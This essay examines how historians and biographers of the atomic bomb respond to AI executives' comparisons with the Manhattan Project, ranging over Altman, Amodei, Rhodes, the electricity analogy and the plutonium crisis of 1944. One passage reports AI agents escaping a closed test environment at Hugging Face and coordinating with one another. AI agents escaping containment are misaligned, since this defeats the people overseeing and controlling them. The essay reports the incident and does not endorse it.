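# What historians of the atomic bomb make of AI executives' comparisons with the Manhattan Project

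## What have AI executives compared with the Manhattan Project, and which historians have replied?

The Manhattan Project was the secret United States Army programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British and Canadian help. It ran from 1942 to 1946, and physicists under J. Robert Oppenheimer designed the weapons at its best-known site, the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. Since about 2015, leaders of AI companies have compared their work with it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has made the comparison several times, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has likened himself to one of the physicists who set the project in motion. A few historians and biographers of the bomb have replied, but most were answering someone other than Altman or Amodei, usually a government department or an interviewer.

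### The project

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, fired neutrons at uranium in the hope of making a new element. Instead they found elements about half as heavy as uranium, which they could not explain. They wrote to Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist and former colleague who had fled Nazi Germany for Sweden. Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch, also a physicist, realized that the uranium nucleus must have split in two. This splitting, called fission, releases far more energy than it takes to start.

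Richard Rhodes, whose book *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) won a Pulitzer Prize, explained the chain reaction in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*. When a slow neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases two or three neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus, so the number of fissions can double with each generation. Rhodes said an explosion that could destroy a city takes about 80 generations. (Eighty doublings make about 10^24 nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium.) The discovery of fission was not secret at first, and German, British and American journals reported it, as did newspapers. According to one of his students, Oppenheimer had a bad drawing of a bomb on his blackboard within a week of the news reaching Berkeley.

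The American government moved slowly at first. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had conceived of a nuclear chain reaction years before anyone knew of fission, wrote to President Roosevelt about the military uses of fission. This led to a small Uranium Committee, which did not get much done, according to Alex Wellerstein's *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013). The work sped up because of calculations from Britain and fear that Germany had a head start. In 1940 Frisch, by then in England, and a fellow refugee, Rudolf Peierls, estimated that a bomb would need about a pound of pure uranium-235, and that a plant to extract it would cost no more than a battleship. Both figures were far too low, but they made the bomb look affordable for a country at war. In 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took over the American work under General Leslie Groves, who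 put Oppenheimer in charge of Los Alamos.

Producing the bomb fuel was slow and expensive. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so the Army built an enormous complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate it. At Hanford, in Washington State, reactors turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, a second bomb fuel. A uranium bomb could fire one piece of uranium into another, like a gun. Plutonium would not detonate properly that way, so the scientists at Los Alamos had to learn how to compress a ball of it with explosives. They tested that design in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August.

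In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science administrator, guessed that the Manhattan Project would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion, which *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan*, a September 2026 article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, estimates at some $36 billion in today's money. According to Wellerstein, Oak Ridge and Hanford took around 80 per cent of the money and Los Alamos took 4 per cent, which challenges the idea of the project as a gathering of geniuses.

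The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, nearly one in every thousand Americans by Wellerstein's count, and the vast majority did not know what they were making. Rhodes told Patel that 600,000 people worked on the bomb, but that figure includes everyone who worked on it at any point during the war, so quoting it as the size of the workforce at any one time overstates the project almost fivefold.

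### What Altman and Amodei said

While OpenAI was still an idea, Sam Altman e-mailed Elon Musk about starting a "Manhattan Project" for AI, according to court papers described in Znews' *Điểm tương đồng giữa Sam Altman và ‘cha đẻ' của bom*, a Vietnamese article on Altman's likeness to Oppenheimer. In 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, a New York Times editor asked him to recommend a favourite book, and he chose *American Prometheus*, the Oppenheimer biography by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin.

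Altman's best-known remark is about scale. In the New York Times of 31 March 2023, Cade Metz (2023), in *The ChatGPT King Isn’t Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*, described a dinner at which Altman called the Manhattan Project a "project on the scale of OpenAI — the level of ambition we aspire to". Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear* (2023) points out that the dinner took place in 2019, when OpenAI was a research laboratory with no mass product and ChatGPT was three years off. In that context, the remark is a statement of aspiration. But it was published in the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and it is easy to see why some readers took it for a boast about a finished machine. In the same conversation, Altman paraphrased Oppenheimer to the effect that technology happens because it is possible, which is closer to an excuse than to a claim about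 scale.

He has also conceded one large difference, which is that the government ran the Manhattan Project but does not run OpenAI. In 2023 he told New York Magazine that he had sympathy for the idea that something like OpenAI is "supposed to be a government project" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Two years later, Altman made a comparison about conscience rather than scale in an interview on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, *This Past Weekend*. Lichtenberg (2025) reported on the interview on 24 July 2025 in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’*. In Benzinga's *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project*, Altman describes times in the past when researchers looked at what they had made and asked themselves, "what have we done?" Windows Central prints almost the same sentence, with a small difference in the opening words, so the quotation is reasonably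 secure. Benzinga's writer adds that OpenAI's researchers sometimes feel the moral weight felt by those who watched the 1945 test, but this is the writer's interpretation and is stronger than Altman's quoted words.

A third version, in The American Bazaar, goes further. It quotes Altman as saying that he "sort of felt like it was the Manhattan project" when he was testing GPT-5. The other two accounts do not have that phrase, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. Altman also drew a comparison that day with the transistor, a component that went into nearly everything, and called it "a less dramatic example than the atomic bomb".

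In a 2026 interview, Mark Guiducci, the editor of Vanity Fair, brought up Oppenheimer. Sam Altman replied that he did not want to show "false modesty" but that AI was "a collective effort", the work of "a relatively small number of brilliant scientists and engineers". *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, a hostile column in Mint, reports the exchange, and its writer thinks Altman enjoys the comparison. Altman was describing AI, and his description would be wrong for the bomb, as Wellerstein's figure of 4 per cent for Los Alamos shows. Arguably it fits the AI industry of 2026 no better, given what that industry now spends on buildings and chips.

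Amodei's comparison is about danger and what a person who sees it ought to do. In June 2026 Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer, a question listed with Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). According to the published summary of the shorter broadcast, Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he identified with Szilard, not Oppenheimer, and stressed the need for checks and balances. Szilard lobbied for the bomb in 1939, but in July 1945 he and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to drop it on cities without warning.

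Part of the danger Amodei has in mind already exists. He told Chang that some of the first companies to try one of Anthropic's models had called it "a super weapon" and begged him not to release it. In the longer interview, he also put the chance of a collapse of civilization at 10 to 25 per cent and said that Anthropic's work lowers it. Those are his own estimates, and they aren't based on a calculation like the one Frisch and Peierls did.

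The executives have made less of urgency than of any other part of the analogy. Altman told Von that AI companies were in a race and that somebody else would move quickly if OpenAI did not, but in Lichtenberg's account he did not link this to wartime. American officials have made that link. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* records that the congressional commission on economic and security relations with China recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first, and that the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Scholars have directed a good deal of their criticism of "a Manhattan Project for AI" at officials like these.

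### Who replied, and to whom

In this debate, "historians say" refers to a handful of writers, not a survey of the profession. They have replied mostly in interviews and essays that were not peer-reviewed, and several of the essays are older than the AI systems people now argue about. Some of the best-known respondents are independent authors with no university post in history, though that does not make them wrong about 1945. A remark on a podcast should carry less weight than a footnoted book, even when both come from the same person.

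Jennet Conant is the one who responded directly to Altman's words. She has written six books, including *109 East Palace*, about wartime Los Alamos. Her grandfather was James B. Conant, the president of Harvard who helped to oversee the bomb's development and later opposed the hydrogen bomb. Her essay appeared in the Californian magazine Alta in 2023, shortly before the release of Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*. She found the scene with the sweet wine as frightening as anything likely to be in the film, and she advised Altman to remember how fast Oppenheimer fell from hero to outcast once the government had what it wanted from him. But she misreports the remark. She writes that Altman compared the Manhattan Project with "his GPT-4", whereas Metz reports that he compared it with OpenAI, and GPT-4 did not exist at the time. The error weakens her portrait of a man gloating over a particular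 product, but not her warning about haste.

In the 2023 interview, Patel told Rhodes that *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* had become a cult classic among people who build AI, which Rhodes had not known. Patel explained that they saw their own field in its early chapters, and he suggested Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as a modern Szilard. People were therefore already comparing AI researchers to the bomb's physicists before Amodei did. Rhodes answered that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy". When Patel later asked about the habit of demanding a Manhattan Project for various problems, Rhodes was dismissive, saying that it had been a special time with a special problem.

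Anthropic's employee book club ordered 100 copies of Rhodes's book, and in late 2025 he travelled to San Francisco to speak to its members. When Cory Weinberg of The Information visited him in August 2026, Rhodes, aged 89, said he was most struck by the "moral panic" about AI, and he recalled preachers who had called coal the devil's excrement. Weinberg also reports that Amodei feels an attachment to Szilard, and that Rhodes has never met Amodei. Rhodes's two interviews do not flatly contradict each other, since coal also transformed a great deal. But in 2023 he was saying that people had no idea what was coming, and by 2026 he was reassuring them that societies slowly bring new machines under control, so the year matters when citing him.

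He also risks errors by speaking from memory in interviews. He told Patel that Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience, did so in May 1945 after hearing of Germany's defeat. Rotblat actually left in late 1944, while the war in Europe was still going on. The difference matters to an argument about when a scientist ought to stop.

The fullest reply is *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, which the historian of science Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina published on the website 3 Quarks Daily on 5 August 2019. It sets out five differences and one likeness. Martin and Halina name Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had called for a crash effort, and Ron Brachman, formerly of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, who thought it would probably take a Manhattan Project to give a machine the competence of a three-year-old.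 They also had in mind the common comparison of the Manhattan Project with DeepMind, the London company, now part of Google, that was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work as well as people. They cannot have been answering Altman, because his dinner remark, made the same year, did not become public until 2023.

One of the five differences Martin and Halina identified is now partly out of date. They wrote that the level of investment in the bomb was unprecedented and that no AI project came near it. The best-funded government strategies they could find ran to nearly $2 billion, while they put the Manhattan Project at $30 billion in 2019 money. Seven years later, La Nación puts the planned 2026 investment of the largest American cloud and AI companies at between $660 billion and $725 billion, or one Manhattan Project every 19 days.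 But Martin and Halina also pointed out that the money for the bomb went to a single well-coordinated project. The 2026 money belongs to competitors, and much of it buys data centres that will serve many kinds of customers, so they still have a case on that point.

Wellerstein's essay is older still, and it does not concern AI. He is a historian of nuclear secrecy, and he wrote it for the Federation of American Scientists in November 2013 because he was exasperated with the phrase "Manhattan Project". He found that almost every week somebody was calling for a new one, for cancer, for cybersecurity, even for nutritional supplements. He searched Google's scanned books and discovered that the expression was rare during the Cold War and became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His essay is useful for the AI comparison mainly for its facts about the original project, especially the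 costs and headcounts. It predates OpenAI by two years, so it is not evidence that he is a critic of Altman.

The more recent essays are aimed mainly at governments. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, apparently by Eric Ross, answers a social media post in which the US Department of Energy called for one. The essay is open advocacy for demilitarizing AI development. Adam Tooze, an economic historian and not a specialist on the bomb, objected in a 2026 Financial Times column to the White House's habit of tying its Genesis AI initiative to the wartime project. In the column's Arabic version, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), he finds the comparison unhelpful because it lends the present a solemnity it has not earned. He also observes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and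 asked for limits on the pace of development, people immediately suspected them of protecting their market.

Two more scholars approach AI from their specialties in nuclear history. Kai Bird and Sherwin wrote the Oppenheimer biography that Altman recommended in 2015. Elisabeth Röhrlich is a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspection body founded in 1957, which Altman cited in 2023 as a model for AI oversight.

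## Is AI as momentous as the bomb, or a different kind of technology?

Richard Rhodes's two judgements of AI sound quite different. In 2023 he told Patel that it was "at least as transformative" as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. In 2026, speaking to The Information, he likened the fear of AI to the "moral panic" over coal and the car. Both supporters and critics of the AI companies can find a quotation from Rhodes that suits their case.

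### Rhodes in 2023 and in 2026

The 2023 remark followed a long answer about the bomb's effect on war. Rhodes said that deaths from war rose almost exponentially from the eighteenth century until 1943, when 15 million people died in the fighting and the Holocaust. After 1945 the figure dropped to one or two million a year and stayed there, which he credits to the bomb. Governments had wanted the bomb because they thought it would add to their power, but it limited what any of them could gain by a large war. He called this an unintended consequence, and said he had been thinking about AI while he described it.

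By "transformative" Rhodes seems to have meant a change in how states behave, rather than a large death toll. His account of the bomb is open to dispute, since alliances and trade also changed a great deal after 1945. He also acknowledged that the peace depends on a standing threat to destroy the human world.

He then told Patel that AI was frightening a lot of people, that others were refusing to face it, and that some wanted to regulate it by law, "which certainly we should do". He said governments had tried that with nuclear weapons, with some success.

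By 2026, Rhodes was speaking of déjà vu. He told Weinberg that the sense that a new technology will destroy the world has "come up every time", citing the English preachers who denounced coal in the seventeenth century and the protests against the car in the twentieth. Every technology has a dark side and a bright side, he said, and "we slowly surround it with social, legal, moral, cultural controls". Weinberg took this as a challenge to Amodei and his staff, who he says believe they are building a once-in-a-civilization technology. Weinberg added that they might still be right, given a recent series of cyberattacks by AI agents. Rhodes is now writing a comic novel in which robots take over the world but lose to a group of children because the robots are so stupid.

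Rhodes's positions in 2023 and 2026 are compatible, since a technology can transform a society without ending it, and the laws he spoke of in 2023 are nearly the same idea as the controls he spoke of in 2026. He wasn't an alarmist in 2023 either. When Patel asked him about biological weapons, he repeated a scientist's opinion that evolution had already tried the worst combinations, and said the scientist was probably right. But in 2023 he compared AI with nuclear weapons, which governments have to keep under control permanently, and in 2026 he compared it with two technologies that people got used to. His later, calmer view also relies heavily on the word "slowly".

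### How good a guide are earlier fears?

Rhodes is right that this kind of fear is old. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes a belief, widespread well before 1945, that new weapons would eventually destroy civilization. The belief turned up even in books on unrelated subjects, such as a 1932 history of metals in which T. A. Rickard wrote that civilization "obviously is menaced by the misuse of the very products" that had made it possible.

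But Rickard's case doesn't fit the idea of a moral panic well, because he and his contemporaries correctly reasoned that each war would bring more destructive weapons than the last. Thirteen years after his book came out, a single aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima.

People also make the opposite mistake of dismissing technologies that turn out to work. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* quotes an April 1942 letter to Stalin in which the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov said the main argument against work on uranium was that success would be too good to be true, because "Nature seldom proves favorable to man." A list of panics that came to nothing leaves out dismissals like this one. Writing in Alta in 2023, Conant described a generation that greets each technical advance with "wide-eyed excitement and optimism", but also many people, herself among them, who were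 watching the progress of AI with dread.

Thelot goes further than Rhodes in *The AI Apocalypse*, treating predictions of AI doom as the latest version of a very old religious story, more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" than as a guide to policy. That may explain why the story appeals to people, but it doesn't show whether a particular machine is dangerous. Someone could have used the same argument in 1939 to dismiss warnings about the bomb.

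The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, bases his argument on the technology itself. In a 2026 conversation with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he called biological warfare and possibly nuclear war real threats to human existence, but AI a "made-up risk" made famous mostly by science fiction. He compared it to the risk of aliens landing tomorrow. Kaplan doesn't belittle the technology, and by Mounk's account he has argued that artificial general intelligence may already be here, though there is no agreed test for it. His view that AI brings large change but little danger is close to the one Rhodes had reached by 2026.

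The historian Niall Ferguson, who writes mainly about empires and finance, took the other side in 2023. In *The Aliens Have Landed and We Created Them*, published in Financial Advisor, he wrote that the "obvious analogy" for AI was with nuclear weapons and biological warfare. He argued that people knew very early that research in both fields could lead to death on a vast scale, yet attempts to limit the spread of the weapons only partly succeeded. On his reading, the early fears were well founded, but governments acted on them too late.

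Opponents of AI regulation like to cite the worry among some Manhattan Project scientists that the first test might set fire to the atmosphere. It did not, and they argue that today's fears about AI will pass too. The columnist in Mint replies that only a few scientists held that fear, and that Oppenheimer set it aside after consulting colleagues and reviewing their calculations. By contrast, the columnist writes, "all of AI's inventors and leaders" admit that it may bring physical disaster. Kaplan shows that "all" is too strong, but the point about calculations is much better. The physicists could compare how fast a burning atmosphere would lose heat with how fast it would produce it. Nobody can do a comparable calculation to show whether AI will cause a disaster.

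### Harms that people can learn from

The main objection to Rhodes's later view is that neither coal nor the car could cause a single irreversible catastrophe. Coal smoke damaged lungs for centuries. In December 1952 a smog killed thousands of Londoners within days, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. Cars killed people a few at a time, and governments responded over decades with driving tests, speed limits and seat belts. In both cases the rules came after the damage, and this was tolerable because each accident left almost everyone alive to learn from it. (Coal is not a perfect example even so. The carbon dioxide from burning it will stay in the air for centuries, and no preacher of the 1600s warned about that.)

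A large nuclear war would not leave the same opportunity. Rhodes knows this, since he told Patel that the bomb restrains war only because it hangs over everyone like the sword of Damocles. The bomb is the technology he has studied most closely and the one that fits his pattern worst, but his 2026 examples leave it out.

How much this objection counts against him depends on whether AI could cause such an event, and there is little evidence on that. Amodei's figure for the risk of a collapse is only his own estimate. Rhodes said in 2023 that the scientists he had known were absorbed in their present work and might not be the best people to predict where it would lead. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on Amodei's figure, but it applies equally to the predictions of AI builders who expect no trouble.

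The bad events so far have been of the kind people can learn from. One was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As Mounk described it to Kaplan, AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and coordinated with one another while searching online for help with their assigned problems. Kaplan did not think this pointed to a threat to humanity. The incident fits the pattern of harm first and controls afterwards, but that pattern is reassuring only if later failures are also small enough to recover from, which a small failure can't establish.

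### The electrical grid as the better comparison

Most scholars who reject the Manhattan Project comparison think AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one with many uses across the economy, like electricity, whereas the bomb was built to do one thing. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) responded to proposals for nuclear-style regulation of AI, including one from Altman. They accept that AI and nuclear weapons both carry catastrophic risks. Their list of differences starts with AI being general-purpose and includes the claim that its advantages don't level off. This second difference is important because a country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another thousand warheads, while a company or an army can keep finding new uses for a more capable model.

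Martin and Halina worked out the electrical comparison in their 2019 essay. They give several reasons for preferring the grid:

- Engineers and companies built it piece by piece and joined it gradually to systems that already existed.
- People disagreed a good deal about what form it should take and who should control it.
- Private firms started it, and governments had to regulate it before it could work at a large scale.
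- Its effects reached almost everywhere but were diffuse, so that no single day stands out as the one on which it changed the world.

They admit that the grid is "pedestrian and mundane" beside a nuclear weapon, but they see this as an advantage. In their view, the nuclear comparison encourages people to imagine either utopia or ruin, and leaves little room to discuss the small but influential changes that AI might make to existing systems. They also doubt that any "magic bullet" will solve poverty, disease or war, however many talented people work on it.

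Most of this agrees with the history of electricity. Thomas Edison's company opened its Pearl Street power station in Manhattan in 1882 to light a few blocks, then fought its rivals over direct and alternating current. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of wires above a Manhattan street, in front of a crowd, and in the scare that followed the city cut down many of the overhead lines. Rhodes could add that scare to his list of panics, although it had a good cause and made the streets safer. More than 50 years after Pearl Street opened, only about one American farm in ten had electricity.

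The essay makes the regulation of electricity sound tidier than it was. New York and Wisconsin set up state commissions to oversee electricity companies in 1907, but in the 1920s holding companies spread across state lines, outside the authority of any state commission. Congress acted in 1935, three years after the collapse of one of the largest, the group built by Samuel Insull. Regulation grew along with the industry but often lagged behind it, so even if the grid is a good model for AI, its history gives no assurance that the rules will arrive in time.

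The comparison with electricity is weakest on speed. Klyman and Piliero note that ChatGPT gained a million users in days and 100 million in months. Electricity companies had to run a wire to every customer, but AI companies could use the existing internet, so a change to one model can reach millions of people in an afternoon. Martin and Halina, like Rhodes, rely heavily on the claim that change happens "gradually" and "slowly." The record since 2022 does not support them well on how quickly people start using AI, though it supports them better on how long firms take to reorganize around it.

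### Testing the two comparisons

Whether AI looks more like the bomb or the grid depends largely on how it is used. Finding security flaws in software is about as close to a weapon as current AI gets. Any large program contains mistakes its makers haven't noticed. A person who finds one first can use it to break into machines running the program until the maker issues a fix and the owners install it. A model that finds such mistakes quickly gives a small group the power to do a lot of damage from a distance. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, this worried Anthropic's leaders about Mythos, a version of the company's Claude model that they thought could disrupt and defeat cybersecurity.

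Even here the likeness to the bomb has limits. In their 1940 report, Frisch and Peierls wrote that they could think of no structure that would protect people against an atomic explosion. The only defence they could suggest, as Rhodes recounted to Patel, was to have a bomb of one's own and threaten to use it. A software flaw, by contrast, can be repaired, and a defender can run the same model to find it before an attacker does. The attack stops working once the owners install the repair. The danger is greatest where repairs are slow or impossible, for example in old hospital equipment or the controllers in a power station.

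Drafting office documents is one of the uses of AI least like the bomb. A model that writes letters, minutes and reports spreads through thousands of workplaces, saves some time, introduces some errors and changes what employers want from junior staff. It has no equivalent of the Trinity test. Its effects also depend on how people rearrange their work around it, as they did with electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, and most of the gain came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building differently. For this use of AI, electrification is clearly a better comparison than the Manhattan Project.

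But the same product can have both uses. Mythos, for example, is a version of Claude, a chatbot that people use to write documents. Klyman and Piliero similarly note that a system that helps chemists make new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and a tool that writes a company's mass e-mails could just as easily produce disinformation. In 2019 Martin and Halina could separate general AI, which did not exist, from narrow systems that played chess or recognized faces, and they advised anyone using the analogy to make clear which kind was meant. That was sensible then, but a single model now does many of the jobs they would have assigned to distinct projects, so a speaker has to specify the use as well as the system.

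The electric grid also helped make the bomb possible. The Army chose Oak Ridge and Hanford partly because both were near large supplies of hydroelectric power, and the plants there used enormous amounts of it. A general-purpose technology can make weapons possible without being a weapon itself, and that may describe AI better than the usual comparisons with either the bomb or the grid.

### Comparing AI with nuclear technology as a whole

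A defender of the nuclear comparison can reply that critics focus on the bomb and overlook nuclear energy. The letter to Roosevelt that Szilard drafted and Einstein signed in August 1939, quoted in Windows on Theory, said that a chain reaction could generate "vast amounts of power and large quantities of new radium-like elements". The drawing on Oppenheimer's blackboard at Berkeley showed a reactor as well as a bomb. Rhodes told Patel that people had been imagining uses for atomic energy for years before anyone knew how to release it. They thought a glassful of fuel would take the liner Queen Mary back and forth across the Atlantic 20 times, and a car would run for months. In 2023, Rhodes himself compared AI with both nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, which is a fairer match than the bomb alone.

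The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) takes a similarly broad view, treating the atomic bomb as a case study in the development of a transformative technology, with lessons for AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. The case interests him because teams in several countries knew in advance that their work might have tremendous consequences. His approach requires only that AI's builders be in a comparable position, not that AI resemble a weapon, so most objections about the kind of technology AI is don't undermine it.

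The wider comparison still has two problems. First, fission reached the public as a weapon, and the first power stations came about a decade later, whereas AI reached most people as a consumer product and its military uses have drawn on commercial work. Second, reactors make heat, electricity, neutrons and useful isotopes, a much narrower range of uses than people have for language models. It is also easier to tell a reactor from a bomb than a helpful model from a harmful one, though people dispute how sharp the nuclear distinction is.

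The history of nuclear energy is also a reason to be cautious about forecasts. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Reactors now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, but customers still pay for it by the unit, and nuclear-powered cars never came into use. The physicists were right about the energy in the nucleus, but the people who expected it to transform everyday life were mostly wrong. Rhodes's 2023 yardstick therefore combines nuclear energy and nuclear weapons, whose effects were very unequal. AI could easily prove as transformative as nuclear energy and still change relations between states far less than nuclear weapons did.

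## Was the bomb a solved scientific problem, and is advanced AI one?

Rhodes told Patel in 2023 that for the bomb "the basic science was in hand". He called the project "a vast engineering program" with very little basic physics in it, and said most of the problems people want to solve this way are not like that. He was dismissing calls for new Manhattan Projects in general, not any AI executive's remark.

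Martin and Halina had already made this into an argument about AI in 2019. It has four premises:

1. The Manhattan Project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and needed very little more.
2. Its goal was tightly defined. Enough of the right kind of atom in a small enough space will explode, so the work lay in how to do the packing.
3. After the Trinity test, everyone on the project knew that it had succeeded.
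4. Nobody understands the principles behind intelligence, or agrees on how to recognize AGI.

They concluded that a crash programme, which spends heavily on several approaches at once to reach a single goal fast, suited the bomb but would be a much riskier investment for AI. The argument is good, but it oversimplifies the bomb's history, and AI has since improved a great deal without the principles they thought it lacked.

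### What physicists knew about uranium

James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, not in 1930 as Martin and Halina write. When the Army took over the bomb project, the neutron, which sets off fission, had been known for only ten years, and fission itself for less than four. "Half a century" is fair for atomic physics as a whole, but the discoveries that mattered most for a bomb were recent.

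A chain reaction grows only if each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission. Many neutrons escape through the surface of a lump of uranium before they hit a nucleus. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share escapes. The critical mass is the amount at which the neutrons produced balance the neutrons lost. To calculate it, physicists need to know how many neutrons each fission releases and how likely a neutron is to split a nucleus. They express that likelihood as an area, called a cross-section, as if the nucleus were a target.

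The early estimates varied enormously. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, in Paris, published a figure of 44 tons. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes this as an estimate for uranium-235, but Perrin was calculating for natural uranium oxide. Frisch and Peierls reached their far smaller figure, 0.6 kilograms, by considering fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. The Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, gives the correct figure for a bare sphere as 46 kilograms. (Rhodes told Patel that the real amount was "just a softball". A 46-kilogram sphere is about 17 centimetres across, so a melon would be closer.)

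Frisch and Peierls had used a cross-section about eight times too large. The cross-section affects how far a neutron travels, and therefore the radius of the sphere. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, the error was much larger in their estimate of the mass. James Chadwick noticed that American measurements pointed to a far smaller cross-section, and he began new measurements with Frisch in Liverpool. In 1941 he told two visiting American scientists that if they could get pure uranium-235, there was a 99 per cent chance of an explosive reaction. That year the British estimate of the amount needed was 10 kilograms, which was still much too low. Physicists were nearly sure that a bomb would work, but they did not know how much uranium it would take.

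Some doubt remained even after Los Alamos opened. According to *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the laboratory's official history, by April 1943 no experiment had confirmed that the nuclear processes in a bomb would work. For example, nobody had counted the neutrons from fissions caused by fast neutrons or checked that they came out quickly enough. The chapter calls failure on these points extremely unlikely, which supports Rhodes. But the staff had to take apart four university accelerators and rebuild them in New Mexico to make the measurements. Mark Chadwick finds that errors in the basic nuclear data often exceeded 25 to 50 per cent at the start and had fallen to 5 to 10 per cent by 1945. Meanwhile, the estimated critical masses rose and fell, and so did the scientists' mood.

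Separating uranium-235 fits Rhodes's description much better. Its atoms are only about one per cent lighter than those of ordinary uranium, and separation depended on that difference. One plant at Oak Ridge pumped uranium gas through barriers full of tiny holes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often, and repeated this thousands of times. Another bent beams of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field, where the lighter ones follow a tighter curve. Physicists understood both methods, and the difficulty was the scale.

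Engineering could go wrong too. The Americans gave up on the centrifuge, which separates the two kinds of uranium atom by spinning uranium gas. After the war, small teams made it work with fairly minor changes, and Ord estimates that it is about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

### The plutonium crisis of 1944

The claim that the science was finished is hardest to defend for plutonium. A Berkeley team discovered it only in the winter of 1940–41, and in 1943 physicists could still only guess at many of its properties. In July 1943, Los Alamos completed its first physics experiment, which counted the neutrons from an "almost invisible speck" of plutonium. The result justified the project's earlier decision to build the reactors at Hanford.

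The laboratory first planned to use the gun design for plutonium too, with a firing speed of about 3,000 feet per second. The danger was spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being hit and releases neutrons. If a stray neutron starts the chain reaction while the two pieces are still coming together, the heat blows them apart and the bomb fizzles. Plutonium-239, the kind the laboratory wanted, rarely splits this way. But in a reactor some of it absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which emits 920 neutrons per gram per second, according to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017).

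The first samples came from a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and contained very little plutonium-240. In 1944 the first reactor-made plutonium arrived from Oak Ridge. Emilio Segrè's group measured it and found far too many stray neutrons for any practical gun. (Two histories of the work, *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021) and *The Taming of Plutonium* (2021), say the plutonium came from Hanford, but the first reactor there did not start until that September.)

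Scientists had partly foreseen the problem. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that the chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned about plutonium-240. According to Bernstein (2007), physicists expected high rates of spontaneous fission but did not expect reactor plutonium to contain so much of the isotope. They could predict the kind of danger from theory but needed a measurement to learn how severe it was.

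On 17 July 1944 the project abandoned the plutonium gun. It could have built another plant to remove the plutonium-240, but not in time for the war. That left implosion, which the official history calls "the only real hope, and from current evidence a not very good one". Oppenheimer had considered resigning that spring, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *“Fat Man” Atomic Bomb*. Instead he gave implosion priority over everything else and reorganized the laboratory around it within a month.

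Robert Serber's lectures to the staff in April 1943 had already outlined the principle of implosion, as *The atomic bomb* (2026) notes, and the laboratory had been expanding work on it since that October. But much was still unknown. The equations for solid metal under such pressure were too hard to solve by hand, so the theorists used IBM punched-card machines. Photographs of collapsing metal cylinders showed jets racing ahead of the rest of the metal, and some staff wondered whether the jets were an optical illusion. Explosives also tend to push outwards from the point where they are lit, but the bomb needed a single wave closing in on the centre. The solution was a set of shaped charges that focused the blast much as a lens focuses light.

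Whether this counts as basic science depends partly on how the term is defined. Nobody had to find a new law of nature, and Rhodes himself listed exploding plutonium without a gun among the problems the project solved. Martin and Halina's claim that the project needed very little nuclear physics is harder to defend. Scientific work took only 8 per cent of the budget, but Ord points out that money is a poor measure of problems that need insight. He doubts that the implosion bomb would have been ready in time without the mathematician John von Neumann, the chemist George Kistiakowsky and Teller.

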